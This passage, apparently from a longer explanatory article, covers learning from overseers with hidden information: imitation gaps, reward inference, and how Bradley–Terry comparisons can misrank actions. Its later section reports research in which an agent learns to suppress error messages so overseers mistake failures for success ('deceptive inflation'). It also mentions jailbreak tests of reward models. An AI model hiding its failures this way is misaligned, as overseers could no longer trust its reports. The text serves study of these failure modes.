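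This is possible if and only if the learner can observe a set of features that explains all of the association between the expert's action and the outcome, except the action's own effect. The learner should then copy how often the expert takes each action given those features.

In their example, a learner studies drone footage of motorway traffic. Drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone can't see from above. In a simplified version with two actions, the right action depends on both the tail light and what the drone records, and the driver always chooses correctly. But in the footage, both actions are equally common in every situation the drone records. The learner copies these frequencies perfectly and succeeds half the time. If the light influenced the driver but not the outcome, the same copying would match the driver's results.

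The criterion implies, surprisingly, that a learner can do better by ignoring something it observes. In another version of the motorway example, the drone also records whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car reacts to the same tail light and also to the weather, which affects the outcome but which the drone doesn't record. A learner that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the expert's outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions. When it also used the left car's braking, the distance rose to 0.29.

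This is because the left car may brake in response to either the tail light or bad weather. If it brakes while the light is off, the weather is probably bad. Among scenes where the left car brakes, the expert's reaction to the light is therefore correlated with the weather. A learner that can see neither the light nor the weather can't reproduce this correlation.

Even when the criterion fails, the learner can sometimes use the recorded frequencies to match the expert's success rate. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden factor affects both the expert's action and the outcome, but the learner can observe an intermediate step through which the action takes effect. The expert succeeds 82% of the time and takes the first of two actions in 82% of cases. A learner that takes each action as often as the expert does succeeds only about 70% of the time. But the learner can use the intermediate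 step to estimate the effect of each action and find that always taking the first succeeds 82% of the time. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study the same question for sequences of actions.

All of these results concern matching the expert. No policy available to the car can earn the teacher's 1.0, so the teacher's performance is not imitable. The imitability criterion does not show that slowing down would earn 0.44.

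### Inferring the goal instead of copying the actions

The student could also try to work out what the teacher wants and then plan for itself, an approach called *inverse reinforcement learning*. If the car knew the payoffs in the ambulance example, it could calculate that slowing down is best given what it can see.

The teacher's demonstrations show which action is best in each state but not how much better it is, and the car's decision depends on that difference. Suppose the reward for slowing down in front of an ambulance were −9 instead of −1. The teacher would behave as before, but the average reward for slowing down would now be −0.36, so the car should pull over.

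A learner may also lack the concepts it needs to describe the goal. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study this case in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = ⟨w\*, φ(s)⟩, where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w\* is the vector of their weights, scaled to length 1. The learner observes only A φ(s), where the matrix A may leave out features or blend them. The learner uses the demonstrations to find a policy that, judging by what it observes, collects the same features as the teacher's.

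The *teaching risk* measures how much of the reward lies outside the learner's view:

ρ(A; w\*) = max ⟨w\*, v⟩, over all v with A v = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v is a feature change that the learner can't notice, and the risk ρ is the most that such a change can alter the reward if its length is at most 1. If the learner sees some features and misses others, ρ is the length of the missing part of w\*. For example, if two features have weights 0.6 and 0.8, a learner that misses the second has a risk of 0.8. The risk ranges from 0, when the learner misses nothing relevant, to 1, when it misses everything relevant.

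Haug and colleagues prove that the difference between the true performance of teacher and learner is less than

ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · D

Here ε measures how closely the learner matches the teacher in the learner's own view, σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any change the learner can detect, and D is the largest distance between the total features that any two policies collect. Better imitation shrinks only the term with ε, so the term with ρ remains until the learner can observe more.

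Their smallest example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to scaling. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, whose reward is 0, so the teaching risk is 1. The best policy goes right and moves back and forth between the last two cells, earning a long-run average of 0.75 per step. Going left and moving back and forth between the first two cells looks the same to the learner but earns an average of −0.75.

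The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating something worse, so its best behaviour is not always the best to show. If the teacher moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns a long-run average of only 0.25. But the only other fixed policy that looks the same to the learner is the mirror image, which earns −0.25.

In tests on larger grids, the learner's results varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theory predicts. But the bound was far too pessimistic, and many learners did well despite a fairly high risk. This happened most when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones, because the learner then needed to recognise only one rewarding place, even a distant one. Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features one at a time, which for a machine could mean installing a sensor. Adding the feature that most reduced the risk worked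 better than adding one at random.

### Copying only where copying is possible

If a reward is available during training, the student can copy the teacher in some situations and learn from the reward in others. ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, weights the two automatically. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation and measures the divergence d between this policy and the teacher. Imitation gets a weight of e^(−αd) and the reward gets the rest, so a larger α makes the weight on imitation fall faster as d grows.

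In Poisoned Doors, nothing the student sees predicts which door the teacher will open, so the student's choice depends on the reward. The code is the same in every game, so the student can copy it. The table gives the average reward for several tasks, where 1 is the best the student can achieve. For each approach, it shows the expected result of the best of ten randomly chosen settings.

| Task | Reward only | Copying only | Copying and reward | ADVISOR |
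|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Cross a grid with lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| The same in the dark, with a light switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cross a grid with walls in the dark, with a light switch | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

In the dark grids, the student sees nothing until it uses the switch, which the teacher never touches because it knows the way without light. Only ADVISOR had much success there, and it still failed often in the grid with walls, where it scored 0.45.

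Weihs and colleagues designed some of these tasks to expose the imitation gap, so results on standard tasks are better evidence of practical value. In a simulated home where the agent had to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reward alone and 77% for copying alone. When the agent had to find an object, reward alone succeeded slightly more often than ADVISOR (32% compared with 30%), though ADVISOR learned faster at first.

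The ambulance example shows a weakness in the weighting. With α = 8, a value in the range Weihs and colleagues tried, imitation gets a weight of 0.9⁸ = 43% on a clear road and almost zero when there is an ambulance. The student therefore copies "keep driving" but hardly ever "pull over", although the two scenes look identical to it. Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can differ between such states and suggest averaging it over them. Imitation would then get a weight of about 7% in both scenes.

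### Adding the cost of finding out

Without a reward signal, ADVISOR has nothing to switch to. Vuorio and colleagues address this case with a Bayesian method, which starts from stated beliefs and updates them with evidence. Their main example is a game with two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point. The teacher knows where the tiger is and never listens, so a student that copies the teacher opens a door at random and loses 45 points on average. If listening always reveals the tiger, a student that listens first earns 9 points in total, ignoring discounting.

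The method infers from the demonstrations that gold is good and the tiger is bad. It can't infer the penalty for listening, because nobody demonstrates listening, so the designer has to supply an estimate. The agent then trains in a simulator to find the policy that does best on average, given that it doesn't know where the tiger is.

If the estimated value of listening was close to that of gold, the agent listened many times and almost always found the gold. At the extreme, it listened forever. If the estimated value was low, the agent listened less and met the tiger more often. In a larger maze with the same choice, a range of middle values led to about the same behaviour as a hand-designed reward, while an agent without any estimate picked its first door at random.

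With perfect hearing, listening once is worth a penalty of up to 55, so a rough estimate is enough in the simplest version of the game. But the designer must also know which actions count as safe exploration, and these may be hard to list for a real robot. Vuorio and colleagues also relied on knowing exactly how to update beliefs about the hidden state, which is possible in few real tasks.

### Teachers that use only shared information

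ADVISOR and the Bayesian method assume a fixed teacher. If the teacher is also a program in training, developers can instead make it behave in a way the student can copy. In the ambulance example, the teacher would slow down, and a student that copied it would earn 0.44.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, treat the teacher's and student's observations as each having a shared part and a private part, and train the teacher on the shared part alone. Their method, RAIL, uses one network to turn the teacher's observations into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the student's. Training pulls the two lists together when they come from the same moment and pushes them apart when they come from different moments. Private information doesn't help match the lists, so it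 tends to drop out.

The teacher learns a policy from rewards using only its list. The student then uses the same policy with its own list in place of the teacher's. During training, RAIL stops the reward from changing the two networks, a step called *gradient blocking*. Otherwise the teacher's network would learn to pass on private information, because doing so earns more reward.

Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL in four simulations:

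- In Corners, the agent must reach one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which.
- In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, and the student sees only the three in front of it.
- In CollectHealth, the agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they are, and the student has a camera.
- In QuarterCheetah, the agent controls a running robot. The teacher knows the position and speed of its joints, and the student sees only the right half of the camera image.

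The table shows the student's success rate, or its return in the last row.

| Task | Copying recordings | Corrections | RAIL | RAIL without gradient blocking | Reward only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 98% | 71% | 78% |
| QuarterCheetah | −268 | −484 | 2,510 | 1,899 | 1,824 |

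The 24% in Corners is roughly what an agent would achieve by heading for one corner at random and never trying another. The corrections come from DAgger, in which the student acts and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the right action. These corrections helped a lot in CollectHealth but didn't solve the tasks where the student most needed to search or look around.

Without gradient blocking, the RAIL teachers still succeeded 93–100% of the time in the first three tasks, but their students failed much more often. A separate test in Corners supports the explanation. A small network used to predict the target corner from the full RAIL teacher's list was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing (25%). It predicted the agent's position, which is available to both teacher and student, correctly every time.

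The other methods also matched or nearly matched their teachers once the student had the same information as the teacher, so the imitation gap probably explains most of their failures. An earlier method, SITT, penalises the teacher for actions that the student can't predict. It reached 74% in TunnelVision, but in QuarterCheetah the penalty cut the teacher's return from 2,187 to 963.

In Corners and TunnelVision, a student that learned from the reward alone also succeeded every time, so it didn't need a teacher, and an unrestricted teacher did harm. RAIL outperformed reward alone in the two tasks with camera images, where learning from scratch is harder. All the tests were in simulation, and the method needs pairs of observations from the same moment. Mammadov and colleagues have no proof that the teacher will always learn a policy the student can follow.

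A developer can't block the gradients of a human teacher, but could get a similar effect by showing the teacher only what the student sees. The teacher would then sometimes make mistakes that a better-informed one would avoid.

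## Comparisons: how a hidden feature can reverse a ranking

A student that copies its teacher never learns to slow down, because the teacher never does. An overseer who compares actions can judge any pair, so comparisons can cover slowing down even though the teacher never does it. But comparisons, like demonstrations, don't show how much better one action is than another.

To turn comparisons into rewards, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is still the basis of the most common training objective for reward models according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each option has a reward r, and the overseer prefers a to b with probability

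P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The overseer never states a number, but *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that larger differences push the choice rates closer to 0 or 100%, so the rates carry some information about strength of preference.

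### Correct choices, wrong ranking

Suppose that in each scene, the overseer sees whether there is an ambulance and picks the better of two actions. The reward model receives only the car's observation, which is the same in every scene. On a clear road, the overseer ranks keeping going first, slowing down second, and pulling over last. With an ambulance, the order is reversed. Since 90% of the scenes are clear, the overseer picks the first action in each pair below 90% of the time.

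| Pair | Overseer always picks the better action | Overseer follows Bradley–Terry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep driving over slow down | 90% | 53.9% |
| Keep driving over pull over | 90% | 65.8% |
| Slow down over pull over | 90% | 59.3% |

The last column is for a less consistent overseer, who follows the Bradley–Terry formula within each scene, using the true payoffs. For the first pair, this gives 0.9 × 0.599 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.539.

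Comparisons from either overseer rank driving on first, slowing down second and pulling over last. By expected value, slowing down comes first (0.44), then pulling over (0.1), then driving on (−0.1). A car trained on these comparisons would therefore choose the action with the lowest expected value and drive on in front of every ambulance. The first overseer never made a mistake, and more comparisons wouldn't change the ranking. Comparing actions from two different scenes gives the same ranking, so the problem doesn't come from judging both actions in the same scene.

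This happens because a choice between two options can't show how disastrous the rejected one is. In front of an ambulance, the second overseer prefers slowing down to driving on 99.99% of the time. If the penalty for driving on were 100 instead of 10, this rate could rise by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### What the reward model counts

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the overseer's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. This includes features that only the overseer can see and differences in raters or in their instructions. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention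 it less, which greatly harms the minority who need it.

Their main theorem is that, in such cases, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This assumes unlimited data, every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each option any value. In a Borda vote, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. As a rate, the Borda count is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that an option wins. With the overseer who always picks the better action, keep driving wins 90% of its comparisons, slow down 50%, and pull over 10%.

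The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had, ignoring a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite. Against the same rivals, the model always predicts more wins for an option with a higher reward, so the rewards must rank the options by their actual wins. Here, the best-fit rewards are 1.63 for keep driving, 0 for slow down and −1.63 for pull over. The model then predicts that keep driving beats slow down 84% of the time and pull over 96% of the time, which averages to the observed 90%.

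Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is its rank within each hidden context, averaged across contexts. The −10 therefore counts only as "last of three", the same as the 0 for pulling over on a clear road.

The ranking can be wrong even when most judgements in every pair favour the option with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options. Option a is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, b is worth 3 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest, and c is always worth 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority picks the option with the higher average. But a wins 60% of the time against each rival, while b wins 40% against a and 90% against c, for an average of 65%, so the reward model ranks b first.

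Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such choices, even with unlimited data. In the ambulance example, suppose driving on in front of an ambulance were worth −1.5 instead of −10. The order of the actions in each state would stay the same, so an overseer who always picks the better action would make the same choices. But "keep driving" would now be worth 0.75 on average, making it the best action instead of the worst.

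### When the ranking by average survives

Comparisons have an advantage over scores when a hidden feature affects every option equally. If rain makes every action worse by 3, the scores vary with the weather, but the comparisons within a scene don't change. A hidden feature can change a comparison only if it affects some options more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another favourable case, in which the hidden context adds noise that is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them. Under mild conditions, the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. The car example is far from this case, because "keep driving" is worth either 1.1 more than its average or 9.9 less, while pulling over is worth 0.1 less or 0.9 more.

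The size of the payoffs matters too, if the overseer's choices are noisy. When all payoffs in the ambulance example are ten times smaller, the Bradley–Terry rates change as follows:

| Pair | Rate |
|---|---:|
| Slow down over keep driving | 51.2% |
| Slow down over pull over | 50.9% |
| Pull over over keep driving | 50.3% |

This is the correct ranking. For small differences in reward, the Bradley–Terry curve is almost a straight line, and the choice probability is about one half plus a quarter of the difference. The average choice probability then depends only on the average difference, so the hidden feature no longer distorts the ranking. This works only because the overseer is inconsistent, since an overseer who always picks the better action makes the same choices however small the payoffs are.

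Detecting the correct ranking takes many comparisons. By the two-standard-error rule, establishing that slowing down beats continuing to drive takes about 6,800 comparisons, and establishing that pulling over does takes over 150,000.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn the straight-line argument into a guarantee. They study users with different tastes, but a user plays the same mathematical role as a hidden state. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and let β measure how sharply choices respond to them. The *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the option the method picks. For the Borda count, it is at most

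[(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)]²

The car's payoffs span 11 points, so β is 11, or 1.1 after dividing by ten. The limit is about 30 for β = 11 and 1.21 for β = 1.1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the limit for β = 11 to about 11. These limits are for the worst case, and choosing "keep driving" over slowing down gives a distortion of only 1.05 on the same scale, because the scale starts at the worst possible outcome.

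Part of the loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below the square root of their Borda limit, which is 5.5 for β = 11. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this guarantee by looking for a policy that no other policy beats head-to-head. It would not help the car, though, since "keep driving" beats both alternatives with either overseer.

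Which pairs the overseer compares can also change the ranking. If the car's payoffs are halved, slowing down beats continuing to drive 50.4% of the time. But continuing to drive still has the higher Borda count, because it beats pulling over more often than slowing down does. If pulling over made up less than about a fifth of the options the overseer saw, slowing down would rank first.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated how much different political groups liked each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

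### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in about half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the rest. A reward model trained on all the pairs gets no information about which instruction the rater followed.

In the original data, the prompt often indicated which instruction the labels followed. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the other half were ordinary requests. The researchers therefore had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. The experiment thus shows what happens when the instruction is truly hidden, but it doesn't measure how much harm the original dataset did.

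They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its rankings matched human raters' judgments of helpfulness on the ordinary test set.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
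|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows show their remedy, *distributional preference learning*. The model predicts a distribution of values for each response instead of a single reward. The distribution is either normal, with a mean and a spread, or a set of probabilities for ten fixed values. The model predicts a choice by drawing a value for each response and checking which is larger. A response that some raters like for its helpfulness and others dislike for its harm should get a wide distribution. The cautious versions rank each response by the value that draws from its distribution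 fall below only 1% of the time.

Predicting a distribution by itself made the models slightly worse at rejecting harmful responses, and all of the improvement came from caution. But the distributions did reveal the mixture. In the mean-and-spread version, the visible text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in value for the models trained on one instruction, but 53% for the model trained on both. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

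The remedy would be less reliable for the car. Between two normal distributions, the one with the higher mean wins more than half of the comparisons, so the method would still give "keep driving" the highest mean. Caution would help only if the method also learned that "keep driving" is the risky action. If the overseer always picks the better action, the method can't learn this from the 90% rates, because a wide spread for "keep driving" fits them almost perfectly and a wide spread for "pull over" fits them equally well.

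### When the hidden feature is the rater's state of mind

A rater's reaction can also depend on what came earlier. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who becomes frustrated or amused while reading a long answer. In its model, the agent sees the text so far, but the reward also depends on the reader's internal state, which the agent never sees. Feedback can be a score or a comparison and can arrive at several points during the answer.

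Ignoring the past can lower an agent's success rate even in a tiny problem. In one example, a coin flip at each step decides which of two visible states comes next. The rater is satisfied only if the agent takes the second action until the second state appears, and the first action from then on. An agent that remembers whether the second state has appeared succeeds every time, while one that uses only the current state and the step number succeeds at most 75% of the time.

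Intermediate feedback helps most when the internal state builds up step by step, as with a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit. With four digits and ten options for each, an agent that hears every click needs at most 40 tries, but one that learns only whether the whole combination is right may need 10,000.

Kausik and colleagues' guarantees assume that the rater's internal state is a fixed, though unknown, function of the interaction so far. An agent with enough memory can then learn to infer that state, so feedback can correct errors that depend on it. A rater who is annoyed about something outside the conversation doesn't fit this assumption.

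They also warn against treating a comparison as a score for the pair. An algorithm that maximises the margin by which its first policy beats its second will learn to pair a good policy with a terrible one, because that gives the largest margin.

### Asking how much better

The most direct remedy is to ask people how strong their preferences are. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) showed five people more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and asked how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They then trained the reward model to minimize the squared error between the stated amount and the difference between the two answers' rewards.

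Minimizing squared error on stated differences gives their average, as it does for scores. Comparing "keep driving" with "slow down", the overseer would state a difference of 0.4 on a clear road and −9 with an ambulance, which averages −0.54. Slowing down therefore ranks higher, by exactly the difference between the two actions' expected values. About 110 such judgements are enough to establish this ranking by the two-standard-error rule.

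The scale must go high enough to measure disasters. If it stopped at 3, meaning "much better", the average would be 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.06, and "keep driving" would again rank higher. Whitfill and Slocum also propose dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make them comparable. This could cause the same problem as the division in GRPO if one person judged most of the dangerous scenes.

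The participants reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. The model trained on amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, so the amounts were not just noise. But the participants didn't pay real money, and they were judging chatbot answers, not rare accidents.

Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that choice rates can measure how strong a preference is. People almost always reject both obvious spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat correcting the two as equally important.

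### Recording what the overseer knew

A developer could instead record the hidden feature and give it to the reward model. The model could then learn separate rewards for scenes with and without an ambulance, and training would average them over the scenes that look alike to the car. The car would not need to see the ambulance. This method works only if the overseer's choices within each state depend on how strongly the overseer prefers one action, so it fails with an overseer who always picks the better action. With Bradley–Terry choices, slowing down is better on average if its advantage in front of an ambulance is greater than 3.6. About 110 ambulance scenes in which the overseer never chose to keep driving would be good evidence that the advantage is that large.

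Shirali and colleagues found a way to use such records without a separate reward model. They consider several equally common types of rater and keep only the cases in which every type makes the same choice. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a unanimous choice are the product of each type's odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward differences, which is proportional to their average. In a test with three invented types who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, a reward model trained on unanimous choices agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous choices.

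However, requiring unanimity discards almost all the data. To represent the car's situation, the overseer would have to judge nine clear scenes and one with an ambulance in each group. When all ten choices agree, they favour slowing down over driving on by more than 200 to 1, but they agree in only about one group in 3,700. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method in a broad class that trains the policy directly must discard the disagreements to learn the correct average. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding them but takes more compute and storage.

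If nobody recorded the context, a model may be able to infer it. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes the choices come from several groups of people, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and lets the mix of groups vary with the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's rewards from a few of their choices. Both methods rely on something that persists, such as a person's tastes, so a model couldn't use either to infer whether there is an ambulance in the next scene.

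### What disagreement can reveal

A developer has to know what kind of disagreement the data contain before choosing a remedy. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices are not enough to identify it. If two answers each win half the time, every rater may be wavering, half may firmly prefer each answer, or nobody may have a preference but all had to pick one. The developer should average out the noise in the first case, treat the groups separately in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

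Two changes to data collection separate the cases. Letting people abstain shows how often they have no clear preference. Asking each person the same question twice shows how much disagreement is stable, because when it is, two people give different answers more often than one person changes their answer. In simulations, only a rule that used both kinds of data reliably chose the right response.

Even a stable answer may be little evidence of what a rater prefers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers come from raters who have no underlying preference, and others from weak preferences that the question helps to shape. Such raters would name an amount of money if asked, but the amount would not necessarily be meaningful.

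In the car example, showing the overseer the same scene twice is the equivalent of asking the same person twice. An overseer who always picks the better action gives the same answer both times, but gives different answers on 18% of pairs of scenes that look identical to the car. The developer can conclude that the overseer is responding to something the car can't see. But the repeated choices would be the same whether driving on in front of an ambulance was worth −10 or −1.5.

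## When it helps to tell the overseer more

Because the overseer saw the ambulance, their demonstrations and comparisons were misleading for the car, and their scores were noisy. A developer might therefore wonder whether to show the overseer less. For scores in a one-step task, a simple derivation gives the answer, assuming the overseer is calibrated and sees everything the agent sees. Extra information usually helps because one of these assumptions fails.

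### Same average, more noise

If the overseer sees everything the agent sees, anyone who knows the overseer's observation g(s) can work out the agent's observation f(s). A *calibrated overseer* has beliefs about what they cannot see that match the true frequencies. For example, if 10% of the scenes that look a certain way to the overseer contain an ambulance, the overseer puts the chance at 10%. Such an overseer scores action a by its expected payoff given everything they see:

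U = E[r(s, a) | g(s)]

Over all the scenes that give the agent observation o, the average score is

E[U | o] = E[ E[r(s, a) | g(s)] | o ] = E[r(s, a) | o]

The last step uses the *tower property*: averaging within small groups and then averaging the results, weighted by group size, gives the average of the whole. The result no longer contains g, so all calibrated overseers who see at least as much as the agent give the same average scores. Those averages lead to the best policy given what the agent sees.

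The variance does depend on what the overseer sees. Suppose overseer 1 sees everything that overseer 2 sees, and more. Then overseer 2's score is the average of overseer 1's scores over the scenes that overseer 2 can't tell apart, and the law of total variance gives

Var(U₁ | o) = Var(U₂ | o) + E[Var(U₁ | g₂) | o]

The last term is never negative, so extra information cannot lower the variance. The Rao–Blackwell theorem in statistics uses the same reasoning in reverse to show that replacing an estimate with its average given the relevant data never increases its variance.

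The table compares three calibrated overseers of the car. One sees only what the car sees. Another also sees whether the traffic ahead moves aside, and the third sees whether there is an ambulance, neither of which the car sees.

| Action | Average score from all three | Variance, car's view | Variance, traffic visible | Variance, ambulance visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep driving | −0.1 | 0 | 5.04 | 10.89 |
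| Slow down | 0.44 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Pull over | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The overseer with the car's view could teach the car to slow down with one score per action, while the one who sees the ambulance needs about 150 scores per action. But the zeros in the table assume an overseer who knows exactly how common ambulances are and can average the payoffs without error.

The derivation doesn't cover comparisons or demonstrations, where extra information can change the average message. An overseer with the car's view would demonstrate slowing down. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would also choose slowing down over driving on in 63% of comparisons, compared with 46% for an overseer who sees the ambulance, and more data wouldn't close that gap.

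### When the agent sees something the overseer misses

Tong's warehouse operator can't sense whether a shelf bracket is sound, so she gives the robot's fast grab the same positive score either way. Her scores are right on average over all shelves, but wrong both when the robot senses a sound bracket and when it senses a bad one. More scores would only make the robot more confident that it should use the fast grab when it senses a bad bracket.

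Software agents can also influence what the overseer sees. In an example by Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. The overseer sees only the log, and if the log shows only the drivers, the agent either stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation.

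The table shows each option's average return and how good the option looks to the overseer, for two combinations of success rate and suspicion. Suspicion is the probability the overseer assigns to a hidden failure after reading a log that mentions only the drivers.

| After installing the drivers | True return (50% success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
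|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Standard training from comparisons finds the policy with the highest apparent return. In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, because the overseer might mistake a hidden failure for a harmless stop, which looks better than a visible failure. Hiding errors has a higher apparent return than logging them until the overseer's suspicion exceeds 5/6. In the second case, the agent should stop, but it attempts a hopeless installation to show that it isn't hiding anything.

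Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*, and define both by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the overseer overestimates its return by more on average than the optimal policy's, and it looks better to the overseer. It shows overjustification if the overseer underestimates its return by less on average, but its true return is lower.

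They prove that if each state always gives the overseer the same observation, and training picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over those that are, the chosen policy must show at least one of the two failures. For any policy, apparent return minus true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. This difference must be larger for the chosen policy than for an optimal one, because the chosen policy looks better but is actually worse. The chosen policy must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

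Adjusting the overseer's suspicion doesn't always help. If installing CUDA can succeed but does so less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But at every level of suspicion, trying CUDA with errors hidden looks better to the overseer than stopping, because it leaves either the same log as stopping or evidence of a success. Even an overseer free to choose any pattern of preferences can't always prevent such failures. In another example, two outcomes look identical to the overseer, and attempts at the better one sometimes end in a third outcome that looks different. No consistent preference between the two appearances makes training favour attempting the better outcome.

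Calibration is also harder to maintain here, because the right level of suspicion depends on the agent's current policy. Lang and colleagues prove that an overseer who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly, even with poor observations. In the first case, once the agent always hides errors, such an overseer would know that a log showing only the drivers indicates a failure, and the apparent return would fall from 4.5 to the true 3. Real overseers would have to update their beliefs as the agent learns. And if the agent sometimes stops and sometimes hides a failure, both get the same score, so the credit for each action can be wrong even when the average is right.

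### Interpreting feedback through the overseer's beliefs

If a developer can't show the overseer more, they could model what the overseer believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small settings where standard training chose the wrong action. Training that took the simulated overseer's exact beliefs into account found the best policy in three of them.

It failed in the 50% case above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the two rewards. A reward function that makes success with suppressed errors very valuable, and ordinary success less so, fits the feedback equally well. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and more feedback of the same kind cannot remove it. Their theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful settings, and they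 attribute that success to luck.

People don't hold explicit probabilities over every possible sequence of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. In an early experiment the paper discusses, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this mistake could interpret their praise as praise for grasping, and train the robot to grasp the ball.

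In their model, the return is a sum of feature values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The overseer uses the same values but weights them by how strongly they believe each feature is present. The feedback is ambiguous if these beliefs don't vary enough. For example, if the overseer always believes two features occur together, their feedback reveals only the combined value. This is a problem if the agent can produce one feature without the other.

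A developer who lacks an exact list of the overseer's features can use a richer model instead, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they did not test this.

### When the overseer misjudges how common ambulances are

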